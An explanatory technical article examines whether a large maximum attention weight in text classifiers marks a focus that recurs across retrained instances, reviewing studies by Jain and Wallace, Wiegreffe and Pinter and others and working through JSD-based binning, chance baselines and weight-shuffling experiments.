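# Does a large maximum attention weight show a focus that survives retraining?

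## Attention weights, retraining and the claim about large weights

An attention mechanism is a component of a neural network that assigns a weight to each part of an input and passes the weighted average to the rest of the network. It came out of machine translation, where *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used it to avoid compressing a long sentence into one fixed-length vector. The network reweights the source sentence before producing each word of the translation. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they are easy to plot as a heatmap over the text. Bahdanau and colleagues read their plots as showing which source words counted for more.

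The same reading spread to models that classify text. If a model classifies a film review as negative and the word "waste" is much darker than its neighbours, people may say that the model focused on "waste" and decided accordingly. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) uses this example and reports that such claims are common in the literature. But training involves chance, so a second run on the same data gives a somewhat different network, in which "waste" may not stand out. Even if it does, that alone doesn't establish that the prediction depended on it.

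### From text to weights to prediction

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) uses the line "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch" as an illustration. A classifier given this line must output the probability that the review is positive. It first splits the text into tokens, which here are words. An encoder then turns each token $t$ into a hidden state, the vector $h_t$. In the 2019 studies the encoder is usually a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once forwards and once backwards. The hidden state of "moving" therefore also contains some information about "brilliant" and "performances", and in principle about every other word. When a heatmap shows a weight over "moving", that weight applies to a vector that mostly, but not only, represents "moving".

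Next, a scoring function $\phi$ compares each hidden state with a query $Q$, a vector that represents what the task requires (in question answering, the encoded question). Two common scoring functions are the additive one from Bahdanau and colleagues and the scaled dot product, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Attention Is All You Need*.

$$\phi_{\text{additive}}(h_t,Q)=v^{\top}\tanh(W_1h_t+W_2Q)\qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{dot}}(h_t,Q)=\frac{h_t^{\top}Q}{\sqrt{m}}$$

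Training sets the vector $v$ and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$; $m$ is the number of entries in a hidden state. The division by $\sqrt{m}$ is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the next step, the softmax, into a region where learning nearly stops. The softmax turns the scores into the attention distribution, and the weighted sum of the hidden states feeds the prediction $\hat y$ through an output layer with parameters $\theta$ and an activation function $\sigma$:

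$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp\phi(h_t,Q)}{\sum_k\exp\phi(h_k,Q)},\qquad h_\alpha=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t,\qquad \hat y=\sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha)$$

The maximum attention weight, the largest single weight in one distribution, depends on how widely the scores spread as well as on which token scores highest. Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores raises the largest weight to 0.87 but leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. The length of the text also affects how far a weight exceeds an even share, the weight each token would get if all were equal. A maximum weight of 0.3 is about six times the even share in a 19-token sentence, the average length in one of the sentiment datasets that Jain and Wallace used, and more than 500 times the even share in their hospital discharge summaries, which average 1,858 tokens.

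The last of the three equations has a consequence that is worth writing out. Because the output layer is linear up to $\sigma$,

$$\theta\cdot h_\alpha=\sum_t\alpha_t\,s_t,\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the score the text would get if all the weight fell on token $t$. Moving an amount $\delta$ of weight from token $t$ to token $u$ changes the total by $\delta(s_u-s_t)$. If "brilliant" and "moving" have nearly the same $s$, a model can shift a great deal of weight between them and its prediction will hardly budge.

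Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which runs several attention mechanisms (heads) in parallel in each of many layers. Every head computes a separate attention distribution for every token. The original encoder had six layers of eight heads, so a 20-token sentence produces 960 distributions, and a claim about "the largest weight" is unclear unless it specifies which of them it covers.

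### What another random seed changes

A random seed is the number that determines the random parts of a training run: the initial parameters, the order of the examples and, in many models, which units dropout switches off. A retrained instance has the same architecture, data and settings as the original but a different seed. The base model is the instance that the others are compared with.

In their 2014 translation model, Bahdanau and colleagues drew the initial entries of the two scoring matrices from a very narrow Gaussian and started the vector $v$ at zero. Every score was therefore zero at first, and the softmax gave every word the same weight. Any peak in the finished model developed during training, and the random initial matrices are among the things that can affect which word it falls on.

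Researchers can measure how much each source of chance contributes. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues further trained BERT, a transformer that had already learned from a large body of text, 2,100 times across four classification tasks. They paired every initialization seed with every data-order seed and found that the two mattered about equally. On a paraphrase task, validation scores had a standard deviation of 0.058 among runs with the same initialization and 0.059 among runs with the same data order, compared with 0.061 overall. Only the final layer, with 2,048 of about 340 million parameters, started from random values. They also found that some initializations did well on several tasks.

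Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained small transformers from scratch and recombined the initializations and data orders of ten runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its initialization would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initializations. This need not conflict with the BERT result, since so little of BERT was randomly initialized, but the two results together are a reason to be careful about calling seeds "good".

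What changes with another seed also depends on the code. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, a 2026 paper on models that process images and text, the seed controlled initialization and dropout but was not passed to the routine that shuffles the data, according to the paper's appendix. All three runs in each group therefore went through the training set in the same order. The spread between them leaves out the effect of data order, one of the two sources of chance that Dodge and colleagues measured.

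### Why equally accurate instances can differ inside

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that most modern training pipelines are underspecified, meaning that they can return many predictors that score about the same on held-out data. Which predictor a pipeline returns then depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed. In their experiments, pipelines that differed only in the seed produced predictors with different shortcuts, which are cues that work on the training data but aren't what the task is about.

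Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. They built the training data so that checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the same labels as checking for proper nesting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on data of that kind. When tested on strings like "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule, the models fell into separate clusters. Among models with two or three layers, either rule could emerge, depending on the settings and the seed. The models also differed in the number of layers and heads and the strength of regularization, so this isn't a pure retraining study.

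The sharpest result about attention itself is a proof by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, which also uses brackets, in models that predict the next one. A pair that has already closed should have no effect on what follows, and they proved that under certain conditions a two-layer transformer can predict optimally as long as the effects of the two matching brackets cancel. The effects can cancel without the weights picking out the bracket that still needs closing, even when the weights are perfectly even. One layer's attention can also be close to random while the network computes the same function. Models produced by ordinary training, with at least 97% accuracy, also had very different attention patterns from one another. However, brackets are very different from film reviews, and a proof that many solutions exist doesn't show how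 often training finds different ones.

Yang and Park studied that question with a larger sample, though not for attention weights. Their 278 transformers differed only in seed and ended within 5% of one another in training loss. After further training on a new geometric task, their accuracy on a harder kind of test case ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The difference lay in the internal representations. Moving a poor run's hidden vectors closer to those of a good run raised its accuracy, while training it to imitate the good run's outputs did not.

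### Two distances

Comparing two instances on the same text takes one measure for their attention and another for their predictions. Both Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for attention distributions:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}[\alpha\,\|\,\mu]+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}[\beta\,\|\,\mu],\qquad \mu=\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_t p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

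It is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2\approx0.693$, when the two have no token in common. For predictions they use the total variation distance (TVD), which sums over the possible labels $i$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\tfrac12\sum_i|\hat y_{1i}-\hat y_{2i}|$$

With two labels, the TVD is the difference between the probabilities that two models give the same label. If one model gives a review a 0.99 probability of being positive and the other gives it 0.97, the TVD is 0.02. A high JSD with a low TVD means that the two models made nearly the same prediction with very different attention weights.

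### Three claims in one heatmap

The hypothesis is that a large maximum attention weight shows a focus that survives retraining. It bundles three claims:

- Recurrence: in a retrained instance the peak, the token whose weight towers over the others, is the same token.
- Similarity: the whole attention distribution stays close to the base model's, so the JSD is small.
- Relevance: the peaked token matters to the prediction.

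Any of these can fail without the others. Suppose two instances both peak on "brilliant" with a weight of 0.4, but one puts the remaining 0.6 on "moving" and "performances" while the other puts it on "tom" and "finch". The JSD is 0.42 even though the peak is the same. In a second pair, one instance puts 0.7 on "brilliant" and 0.1 on "moving", the other swaps these two weights, and the remaining 0.2 is distributed identically. The JSD is only 0.25, so by JSD alone the second pair is more similar, even though its peaks are on different words.

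This gap closes for very large weights, where recurrence and similarity more or less coincide. If two instances give the same token the same weight $w$, their JSD cannot exceed $(1-w)\ln2$, which is 0.07 for $w=0.9$. If a weight of 0.9 instead moves to a token that had almost none, and the other weights do not change, the JSD is about 0.62.

An attention weight, however large, does not guarantee that its token is relevant to the prediction. Two instances might both put 0.8 on the full stop at the end of a review. If its $s_t$ is about the average of the other tokens', spreading that weight over the rest of the text would barely change the prediction. (In transformers, some tokens, often the first, draw large weights almost regardless of what they are; these are called attention sinks.) Tokens can also be relevant when the peak does not recur. One instance might put its largest weight on "brilliant"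 and another on "moving", with each word affecting the prediction in its own model.

Li and colleagues found a regular attention pattern that predicted their models' behaviour but did not produce it. In many of their bracket models, some heads gave systematically different weights to positions where the nesting had gone wrong, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. Yet disabling heads showed that some kinds of these heads had made the models worse at following the rule.

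People reading a heatmap rarely distinguish between the claims. They reason roughly that the dark word is the reason for the prediction, and that this reason lies in the text and the task. Neither has changed, so they expect another model that does the task equally well to predict for the same reason and produce the same heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify the premise behind this as one of three assumptions in the literature. Under this "model assumption", two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input are more relevant to the decision, which is the relevance claim.

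The bracket experiments make the model assumption hard to accept, at least when "the same predictions" means the same predictions on ordinary test data. Without that assumption, a peak may fail to recur because the weights never reflected what drove the prediction, or because they did in both instances but the instances had learned different things. Distinguishing these explanations requires a test of relevance inside each model, which retraining alone does not provide.

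### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg show how much the two can differ with an imagined system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. But the highlights would be worthless as accounts of how the system reached its answers. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending may be worse off with a convincing but unfaithful explanation than with no explanation.

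A peak on "brilliant" is about as plausible as an explanation can be, and plausibility may be enough for some purposes. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that on some definitions an explanation need only be a believable reconstruction, so a second, different heatmap would not count against the first. The relevance claim requires more than plausibility, and it is hard to test because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare the explanation with it. A 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem in which researchers rely on proxies with different assumptions, and the results vary with the task and the model. Agreement between retrained instances is best seen as an additional, indirect proxy.

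Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that "faithful or not" is a useful question, since any simplified account of a model will fail on some input. They would rather know on which models, tasks or regions of the input space an explanation is faithful enough to use. Samples with a large maximum weight are an obvious candidate for such a region, because if heatmaps can be trusted anywhere, one would expect it to be where a single word takes nearly all the weight. One way to check is to sort samples by their largest weight before comparing retrained models.

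## Sorting samples by their largest weight and comparing retrained models

Jain and Wallace sorted samples by their largest attention weight in experiments where they altered the attention weights of single trained models. They reasoned that if a distribution has a pronounced peak, it should be harder to find very different weights that leave the prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same plot but replaced the altered weights with those of retrained models. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) did the same in *SEAT*, once with ordinary attention and once with a modified attention they had designed to be more stable.

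Both retraining studies were designed to answer questions other than whether large weights survive. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention normally varies between runs to judge whether Jain and Wallace's altered weights were unusually far from the originals. Hu and colleagues wanted to show that their attention varied less than ordinary attention. Both studies therefore compare whole plots, while the hypothesis about large weights concerns differences between bins within a single plot. The same data are relevant to that hypothesis, but they are harder to interpret than they seem.

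### The procedure

1. Train a base model, then train it again several times with other random seeds. Wiegreffe and Pinter used eight seeds and a bidirectional LSTM. Hu and colleagues, who also used a recurrent network here, trained several instances and chose one of them as the base model.
2. Run the base model on each test sample and record the maximum attention weight.
3. Put the sample in the max-attention bin for that weight. Hu and colleagues use four bins. In the earliest plots of this kind the edges are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and Wiegreffe and Pinter drew theirs on the same axes.
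4. Run the retrained instances on the same sample and compute the JSD between each instance's attention distribution and the base model's.
5. Draw the values in each bin as a density, separately for the two classes.

In symbols, let $\alpha^{(0)}(x)$ be the base model's attention distribution on sample $x$ and $\alpha^{(i)}(x)$ that of the $i$-th retrained instance. Then

$$M(x)=\max_t\alpha^{(0)}_t(x),\qquad D_i(x)=\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(0)}(x),\alpha^{(i)}(x)\big).$$

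$M(x)$ determines the sample's bin, and $D_i(x)$ is the distance between the base model's attention distribution and that of one retrained instance. For example, if the base model gives "brilliant" a weight of 0.62 in a positive review, the review goes into the bin from 0.5 to 0.75. If the JSD between the base model's distribution and a retrained instance's is 0.05, that value is added to the positive half of the bin.

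The densities are violin plots, which are thicker where more values lie. Wiegreffe and Pinter take a shape that is heavy on the left, near zero, to mean that the two models attend similarly on that class. They plot the classes separately, which matters because one class can contain clearer evidence than the other. For example, a few words in a hospital summary may show that a patient has diabetes, but no particular word shows that a patient does not have it.

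If large weights show a focus that survives retraining, the values should lie closer to zero in the higher bins, so the shapes would move left from the lowest bin to the highest.

Researchers still sort attention patterns by their maximum weight. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, describes HeadVis, a viewer whose main display groups a head's attention patterns this way. HeadVis groups them for browsing examples, which is less demanding than using bins to test whether a focus survives retraining.

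### An undefined "maximum"

Both retraining papers caption their plots as densities of "maximum JS divergences", but it is unclear what the maximum is taken over. Jain and Wallace defined it as the largest JSD among several alternative attention distributions found for each sample, excluding any that moved the prediction by more than a small tolerance. Wiegreffe and Pinter do not explain what replaces those alternatives when the comparison is with retrained instances. The README for their released code lists the script and notebook that draw the plots, but does not define the term. Hu and colleagues describe the plotted quantity in their text only as the JSD between the base model and the other instances.

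Each sample may contribute a single value, its largest JSD to any retrained instance. Or it may contribute one value per instance, in which case "maximum" is left over from the older caption.

The largest distance from the base model can depend heavily on the number of retrained instances. Suppose that each instance has a 10% chance of lying more than 0.2 from the base model on a certain sample. With eight independent instances, the chance that the largest distance exceeds 0.2 is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. With twenty, it is 88%. The plotted shapes would therefore move to the right as instances were added, even if the models were just as stable. If the plots show the largest value, readers need to know the number of instances to compare them between papers, but the main text of *SEAT* mentions only "multiple" trainings.

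If the largest value is close to zero, every instance stayed close to the base model on that sample, but a high value may come from a single instance that differed while all the others agreed. The released code includes a list of seeds and a script for retraining with them, so a rerun that plotted every value could show whether this happened.

Jain and Wallace's definition also included a tolerance, which ensured that every JSD in the plot came with a nearly unchanged prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe no such filter for the retrained instances, which may classify some samples differently from the base model. If one instance classifies a review as positive and another classifies it as negative, different peaks are unsurprising and provide little evidence about whether equally good models share a focus. The TVD between the two predictions would identify such samples.

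### What a JSD value implies about the peak

Neither retraining paper works out what a given JSD implies about the peak, but the formula allows it. In texts of three tokens:

| Base model | Retrained instance | Same top token? | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | no | 0.310 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | yes | 0.010 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | no | 0.007 |

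With a maximum of 0.8, the JSD is much larger for a moved peak than for a slightly lower one. With a maximum of 0.4, the top token changes, yet the JSD is smaller than in the second row, where the top token stayed the same. This is because nearly flat distributions are close to one another, whichever token has slightly more weight. A shape near zero in a low bin is therefore not evidence that the instances agree on a token.

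In a high bin, disagreement has to show, and one can calculate how much. Suppose two instances each put at least $m$ on their top token, with $m$ above 0.5, and the top tokens differ. Pool all tokens except the base model's top token into one group. Pooling discards distinctions between the two distributions, so it cannot increase the JSD. The base model now has at least $m$ on its token and the retrained instance has at most $1-m$ there, because at least $m$ lies elsewhere. The JSD between two such pairs grows as they move apart, so it is smallest when the pairs are exactly $(m,1-m)$ and $(1-m,m)$. Their average is one half for each group, which gives

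$$\mathrm{JSD}\;\ge\;m\ln\frac{m}{1/2}+(1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1/2}\;=\;\ln2-h(m),$$

$$h(m)=-m\ln m-(1-m)\ln(1-m).$$

The function $h$ is the binary entropy, which measures how evenly the weight divides between the two groups. The bound is 0.131 for $m=0.75$, 0.193 for $m=0.8$ and 0.368 for $m=0.9$. Two instances reach the bound only when each puts all its remaining weight on the other's top token. The first pair in the table also puts some weight on a third token, so its JSD of 0.310 is well above 0.193.

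This derivation, which is in neither paper, assumes that both instances have a large weight, but the bins guarantee that only for the base model. If the retrained instance has a different top token and its largest weight isn't necessarily large, we know only that it puts at most half its weight on the base model's token. The same pooling argument then compares $(m,1-m)$ with an even split, and the bound drops to 0.034 for $m=0.75$, 0.051 for $m=0.8$ and 0.102 for $m=0.9$.

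One small part of the published plots still supports a firm conclusion. In the bin from 0.75 upwards, a JSD below 0.034 means that the two instances have the same top token. The three lower bins have no such threshold, because the top token can differ even when the JSD is arbitrarily close to zero.

Even in the top bin, a high JSD does not show that the peak moved to another word. For example, in the nine-word line "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the base model might put 0.8 on "brilliant" and 0.025 on each of the other words, while a retrained model puts 0.2 on "brilliant" and 0.1 on each of the others. "Brilliant" is the top word in both, yet the JSD is 0.193, exactly the minimum for two models that put peaks of 0.8 on different words. A violin plot of JSD values therefore does not distinguish a peak that moved from one that shrank.

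The JSD also compares attention weights only by token position. "And" occurs twice in that line, and a peak that moves from one "and" to the other counts as a full disagreement. So does a peak that moves from "brilliant" to the word beside it, although the hidden states of neighbouring words in an LSTM share information. In a long hospital summary that repeats a drug name many times, two instances could peak on different occurrences of the name and have a JSD close to the maximum.

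### What chance would produce

Chance alone does not produce a flat pattern in these plots, so large weights could be more stable than small ones even if the shapes look alike in every bin.

Suppose that in the nine-word line each instance puts a weight $w$ on one word and divides the rest evenly among the other eight, and that after retraining the favoured word is equally likely to be any of the nine. The retrained instance then favours the same word as the base model one time in nine. The figures below are calculated from the JSD formula, not measured, and each row falls into a different one of the four bins.

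| Largest weight in both instances | JSD if the peaks are on different words | Average JSD if the retrained peak is random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| 0.6 | 0.274 | 0.244 |
| 0.8 | 0.460 | 0.409 |

If the instances agreed no more than expected by chance, the JSD values would rise steeply from bin to bin. Even a level plot therefore indicates more agreement among the large weights, although the hypothesis predicts that the values fall. In this simplified setting, an average JSD of 0.1 at $w=0.4$ means that the instances share a top word on 18% of the samples, not much more than the 11% expected by chance, while the same average at $w=0.8$ means that they share one on 78%.

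Real distributions are less tidy, but one can easily make a baseline for them by shuffling a retrained instance's weights at random over the tokens of the text, computing the JSD again, and repeating this many times. Shuffling keeps the length of the text and the flatness of the retrained distribution, and removes only the link between weights and words. Jain and Wallace also shuffled weights, a hundred times per sample, but they did it to see how much the prediction changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter's plots include a comparison with altered weights that Jain and Wallace found by searching for the greatest possible distance. Those weights are close to a worst case, so they are of little use for estimating what chance would produce.

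### Which samples reach the top bin

The bins depend on a single run. Suppose the largest weight on the nine-word line is 0.8 in half of all runs and 0.4 in the other half, always on "brilliant", with the rest spread evenly. Two runs from different halves have a JSD of 0.086. This value falls in the top bin if the base model comes from the first half and two bins lower if it comes from the second. More generally, some samples are in the top bin because this base model happened to give them an unusually large weight. Other runs will tend to have smaller maximum weights on those samples, and this selection effect alone raises the top bin's JSD values.

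Sorting samples by the base model's largest weight matches the situation of someone who has one trained model and one heatmap and needs to know what other runs do when this run shows a large weight. But the answer shouldn't depend on a single base model, since an unusual one would distort every comparison. Eight instances allow 28 different pairs, and each instance can serve as the base model in turn.

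The small number of samples is a further weakness. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test set for diabetes has 1,295 negative and 319 positive summaries. Four bins would each hold about 80 positive summaries if they divided evenly, which they may not. Hu and colleagues describe their selection as "several test samples". The captions give no counts, and a smoothed density drawn from a dozen values can look as reliable as one drawn from a thousand. If a bin holds 20 samples and the instances agree on 80% of them, the standard error of that share is about 9 percentage points, and comparing eight instances on the same 20 samples does not give 160 independent samples.

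Then there is the length of the text. In a text of $T$ tokens the maximum weight cannot be less than $1/T$, so a text of up to four tokens can never be in the lowest bin, and a text of two is always in the upper half. To see what a large weight requires in longer texts, let one token's score exceed all the others' by $g$ and let the others be equal. From the softmax,

$$w=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+T-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad g=\ln\frac{(T-1)\,w}{1-w}.$$

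To get a weight of 0.75, a token needs a lead of 2.5 in a text of five tokens, 4.0 in one of 19 and 8.6 in one of 1,858. Nineteen tokens is the average length in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the collection of short film-review sentences that both retraining studies use, and 1,858 is the average length of the diabetes summaries. Samples in the same bin therefore have very different leads from one dataset to the next.

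Within a dataset, short texts will tend to fall in the higher bins. Two model instances are also more likely to pick the same token by chance in a short text. With four tokens, the chance is one in four. Length could therefore contribute to the pattern the hypothesis predicts even if no model had a stable focus. Comparing only texts of similar length would remove most of this effect.

### Counting top tokens

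Most of these difficulties come from using the JSD for a purpose it wasn't designed for. A direct measure is top-token agreement, the share of samples on which two instances give their largest weight to the same token. Hu and colleagues define a more general version, the top-$k$ overlap, which is the fraction of the $k$ highest-weighted tokens that two distributions have in common. With $k=1$ the overlap is 1 if the top tokens match and 0 if they don't. They use it to keep their modified attention close to ordinary attention, but the definition also applies to two retrained instances.

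For a bin $b$ containing the samples $X_b$, and $R$ retrained instances, the agreement is

$$A_b=\frac{1}{R\,|X_b|}\sum_{x\in X_b}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_t\alpha^{(i)}_t(x)=\arg\max_t\alpha^{(0)}_t(x)\Big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the retrained top token were random, the expected agreement would be the average of $1/T$ over the samples in the bin:

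$$C_b=\frac{1}{|X_b|}\sum_{x\in X_b}\frac{1}{T(x)},\qquad \kappa_b=\frac{A_b-C_b}{1-C_b}.$$

The corrected value $\kappa_b$ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The chance of a match has to be computed for each text and then averaged, because short texts raise the average a lot. For example, a text of 4 tokens and one of 34 have an average length of 19, but their average chance of a match is 14%, compared with 5% for a text of 19 tokens.

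A random token is a lenient baseline, however, because instances that always put their largest weight on the final full stop would agree perfectly. A stricter baseline is how often a fixed rule, such as "always the last token" or "the word that most often has the largest weight in other samples", picks the base model's top token. Only agreement above the best such rule is a sign that the instances respond to the particular text.

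Top-token agreement also has a limitation, since it counts a fall in the weight on "brilliant" from 0.8 to 0.2 as full agreement if the word remains the top token. Recording the weight that each retrained model puts on the base model's top token reveals such changes. If the token stays on top and keeps most of its weight, the peak has recurred. If it stays on top with a much smaller weight, the preference is stable but its strength depends on the seed, and a heatmap from one run exaggerates the preference.

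Agreement should increase somewhat from the low bins to the high ones, because a larger maximum weight means a wider lead in score. In a nine-word line where the other words share the remaining weight evenly, a word with a weight of 0.2 leads them by 0.7 in score, and a word with 0.8 leads by 3.5. If each new seed changed each score only a little, the 0.2 word would often lose the top position and the 0.8 word rarely would. Low agreement in the top bin would be more striking, because separate runs would be giving different words the largest weight, each by a wide margin.

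For someone reading a heatmap, the level of agreement in the top bin matters more than the increase. An agreement of 70% would mean that, for a typical large weight, three in ten retrained instances put their largest weight somewhere else. The violin plots can't show the actual level of agreement, because they identify the top token only for values below 0.034 in the highest bin. All other values give only indirect evidence about peaks.

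## Large weights within a single trained model

Jain and Wallace, who drew the first plots against maximum attention weight, kept a trained model's parameters fixed and changed only the attention weights that reached the output layer, without retraining. If the word with the largest weight drives a prediction, moving that weight to other words should change the prediction, and moving a weight of 0.8 should change it more than moving a weight of 0.2. Their experiments therefore bear on the relevance claim.

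### The datasets and the classifier

Later studies reuse four of their two-class tasks. The F1 score in the last column combines precision and recall, and its best value is 1.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Test samples per class | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | negative or positive sentence from a film review | 19 | 863 / 862 | 0.81 |
| IMDb | negative or positive film review | 179 | 2,184 / 2,172 | 0.88 |
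| Diabetes | hospital summary without or with a diabetes code | 1,858 | 1,295 / 319 | 0.79 |
| Anemia | hospital summary of acute or chronic anemia | 2,188 | 460 / 802 | 0.92 |

Jain and Wallace also used news articles, newsgroup posts, tweets about drug reactions, and datasets for question answering and natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their main classifier was a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention. For comparison, they trained a simpler "average" model in which each hidden state depends on a single word, so a weight over "waste" applies to that word alone.

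### Shuffling the weights

For each test sample, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the tokens 100 times. They plotted the median TVD between the original prediction and the new ones against the sample's maximum attention weight. Many samples with a large maximum weight had a median TVD close to zero. For the review with "waste", which the model gave a 0.01 probability of being positive, the median TVD was 0.006.

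The linear output layer shows what a shuffle can detect. Suppose the peaked token has weight $w$ and the other $T-1$ tokens share the rest evenly. If a shuffle moves the peak to token $u$, the total $\theta\cdot h_\alpha$ changes by

$$\Big(w-\frac{1-w}{T-1}\Big)\,(s_u-s_{\text{peak}}),$$

where $s$ is again the score the text would get if all the weight fell on that token. With $w=0.8$ and 19 tokens, the first factor is 0.79. The median change is then large only if the peaked token's $s$ is far from that of a typical token, however large the peak.

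A small change in probability can also hide a substantial change in the total, because the sigmoid function that turns the total into a probability is nearly flat at both ends. When the total falls from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982, but when the total falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. Jain and Wallace plotted only the change in probability, so some of the samples that barely changed may be confident predictions to which the peak contributed a lot. A plot of the change in the total would have shown how many of these there were.

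There is good evidence that similar hidden states explain part of the result. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) measured "conicity", the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states in the text. Ordinary LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77 across their datasets. On SST the value was 0.68, compared with 0.25 for randomly oriented vectors. If all the hidden states point roughly the same way, any weighted average of them will too.

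Mohankumar and colleagues then added a penalty on conicity to the training loss. On SST this lowered conicity to 0.20 and reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. When they repeated the shuffling test, again plotting the results against maximum attention weight, the altered models' predictions changed much more. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected cause and the effect followed. They also found that ordinary LSTMs put 28.6% of their attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11.0% of the tokens. They suspect that the hidden state at a punctuation mark may summarize the whole context. If so, a peak there would be poor evidence of focus on any particular word.

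The effect of shuffling also depends on the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) drew the same plot for a wider range of tasks. When the input was a single text to classify, shuffling changed the predictions little, even for maximum weights between 0.75 and 1. It changed them considerably more in translation and in tasks with two input texts. Shuffling lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on SST and 5.1 on IMDb, but by 41 on a natural language inference dataset.

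Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to what the weights depend on. With a single text, the scoring function compares each hidden state with a vector that is the same for every input, so attention acts as a gate that scales each token's contribution. With two texts, the weights over one text also depend on the other, and the model needs those weights to relate the two texts.

### Searching for the most distant weights

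Random shuffles are unlikely to find the most misleading heatmap, so Jain and Wallace also searched for one. For each sample with attention distribution $\alpha$ and prediction $\hat y$, they looked for $k$ alternative distributions $\tilde\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\tilde\alpha^{(k)}$ that maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\tilde\alpha^{(i)},\alpha\big)+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\tilde\alpha^{(i)},\tilde\alpha^{(j)}\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha^{(i)}),\hat y\big)\le\varepsilon .$$

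The first sum increases as the alternatives move further from the original weights, and the second increases as they differ more from one another. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where small differences over many possible answers can add up. In practice, Jain and Wallace maximized the objective minus a heavy penalty for exceeding the tolerance, then recorded the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within it.

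For many samples, the result was close to the upper limit of 0.69. Jain and Wallace had expected the search to do worse on samples with a pronounced peak, and it did, but the trend was weak. Every dataset had many samples with a large maximum weight for which very different weights gave practically the same prediction.

The weak trend may understate how much a peak constrains the search. If there were no tolerance to respect, the most distant alternative would put all its weight on the token with the smallest original weight, $p$, and its JSD would be

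$$\ln 2+\tfrac12\big[p\ln p-(1+p)\ln(1+p)\big].$$

In a 19-token text, this limit is 0.59 when the original weights are all equal, and 0.66 when one token has 0.8 and the others share the rest equally. An unconstrained search would therefore produce higher values for larger peaks, but Jain and Wallace's values fell slightly. The two limits are closer together in longer texts, so the correction matters mainly for short texts.

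The search succeeds so often because, with two classes, the alternative weights have to reproduce only a single number, $S=\theta\cdot h_\alpha$. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that an average IMDb review has 179 weights. If one lightly weighted token has an $s$ above $S$ and another has an $s$ below it, some mixture of the two gives exactly $S$. The search also doesn't have to match $S$ exactly. Wiegreffe and Pinter's model gives the "brilliant and moving performances" line a probability of more than 0.998 of being positive, and at 0.998, a tolerance of 0.01 in the probability lets $S$ fall from 6.2 to 4.4. For that line, the search put all the weight on one seemingly arbitrary token.

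### The diabetes exception

On summaries of patients with diabetes, large weights behaved as people reading a heatmap expect. Shuffling the weights changed the predictions a lot, and the search found only alternatives close to the original weights. On summaries without a diabetes code, it found distant ones. Jain and Wallace stress that the diabetes result was an exception, and conjecture that a few tokens indicate diabetes very precisely, so the predicted probability drops when those tokens lose their weight.

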